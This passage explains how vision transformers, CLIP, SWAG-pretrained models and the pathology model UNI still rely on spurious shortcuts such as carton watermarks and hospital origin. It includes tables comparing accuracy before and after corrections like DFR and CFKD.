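Vision transformers are less sensitive to the carton watermark than ResNet-50, but they still use it. Li and colleagues also tested models first trained on much larger collections. SWAG was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and CLIP on images with captions. For SWAG, the researchers compared retraining only the last layer on ImageNet with *fine-tuning*, which adjusts the whole network. In the table, ViT-L networks are larger than ViT-B ones.

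| Transformer | Accuracy lost with watermark | Gain on cartons with watermark | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 6.7 points | 26 points | 5.4 points |
| ViT-B, SWAG, last layer only | 7.8 | 18 | 10.4 |
| ViT-B, SWAG, fine-tuned | 5.4 | 24 | 4.4 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet only | 6.1 | 34 | 6.5 |
| ViT-L, SWAG, last layer only | 5.7 | 6 | 7.3 |
| ViT-L, SWAG, fine-tuned | 3.2 | 20 | 2.9 |
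| ViT-L, CLIP | 4.5 | 12 | 3.7 |

The larger pretrained models generally did better than the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone, but all still used the watermark shortcut, including CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on cartons in LAION, a collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP, so a larger collection can contain the same shortcut.

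How people adapt a pretrained model also matters. SWAG's background gap was more than twice as large when only the last layer was trained on ImageNet as when the whole network was. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy, from the standard ImageNet to a larger version and then to SWAG's data. Transformers had no consistent advantage over ResNets on this measure.

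These comparisons date from 2023, so they do not cover the newest models. More recent evidence comes mainly from medicine. Bender and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jacob Kauffmann and others that found Clever Hans effects in models that learn without labels. Bender and colleagues also cite a study of large pathology models whose features reflected the scanner and the laboratory's preparation methods, which made diagnoses less accurate.

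Bender and colleagues tested one such model, UNI, on the symmetric tissue task, where the hospital is the shortcut. They either trained only a new last layer on the 1,000 images or fine-tuned the whole model. The figures are average group accuracies.

| Network | Uncorrected | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 from random weights | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| UNI, last layer only | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% |
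| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% |

Pretraining gave UNI a 15-point lead over the ResNet-18 before any correction, but both corrections helped UNI less. After CFKD, the ResNet-18 was 3.5 points ahead of the better version of UNI.

Fine-tuning reduced SWAG's reliance on backgrounds but made UNI worse, perhaps because the data differed. SWAG's fine-tuning used more than a million varied photographs, while UNI's used 1,000 images in which the diagnosis could almost always be inferred from the hospital.
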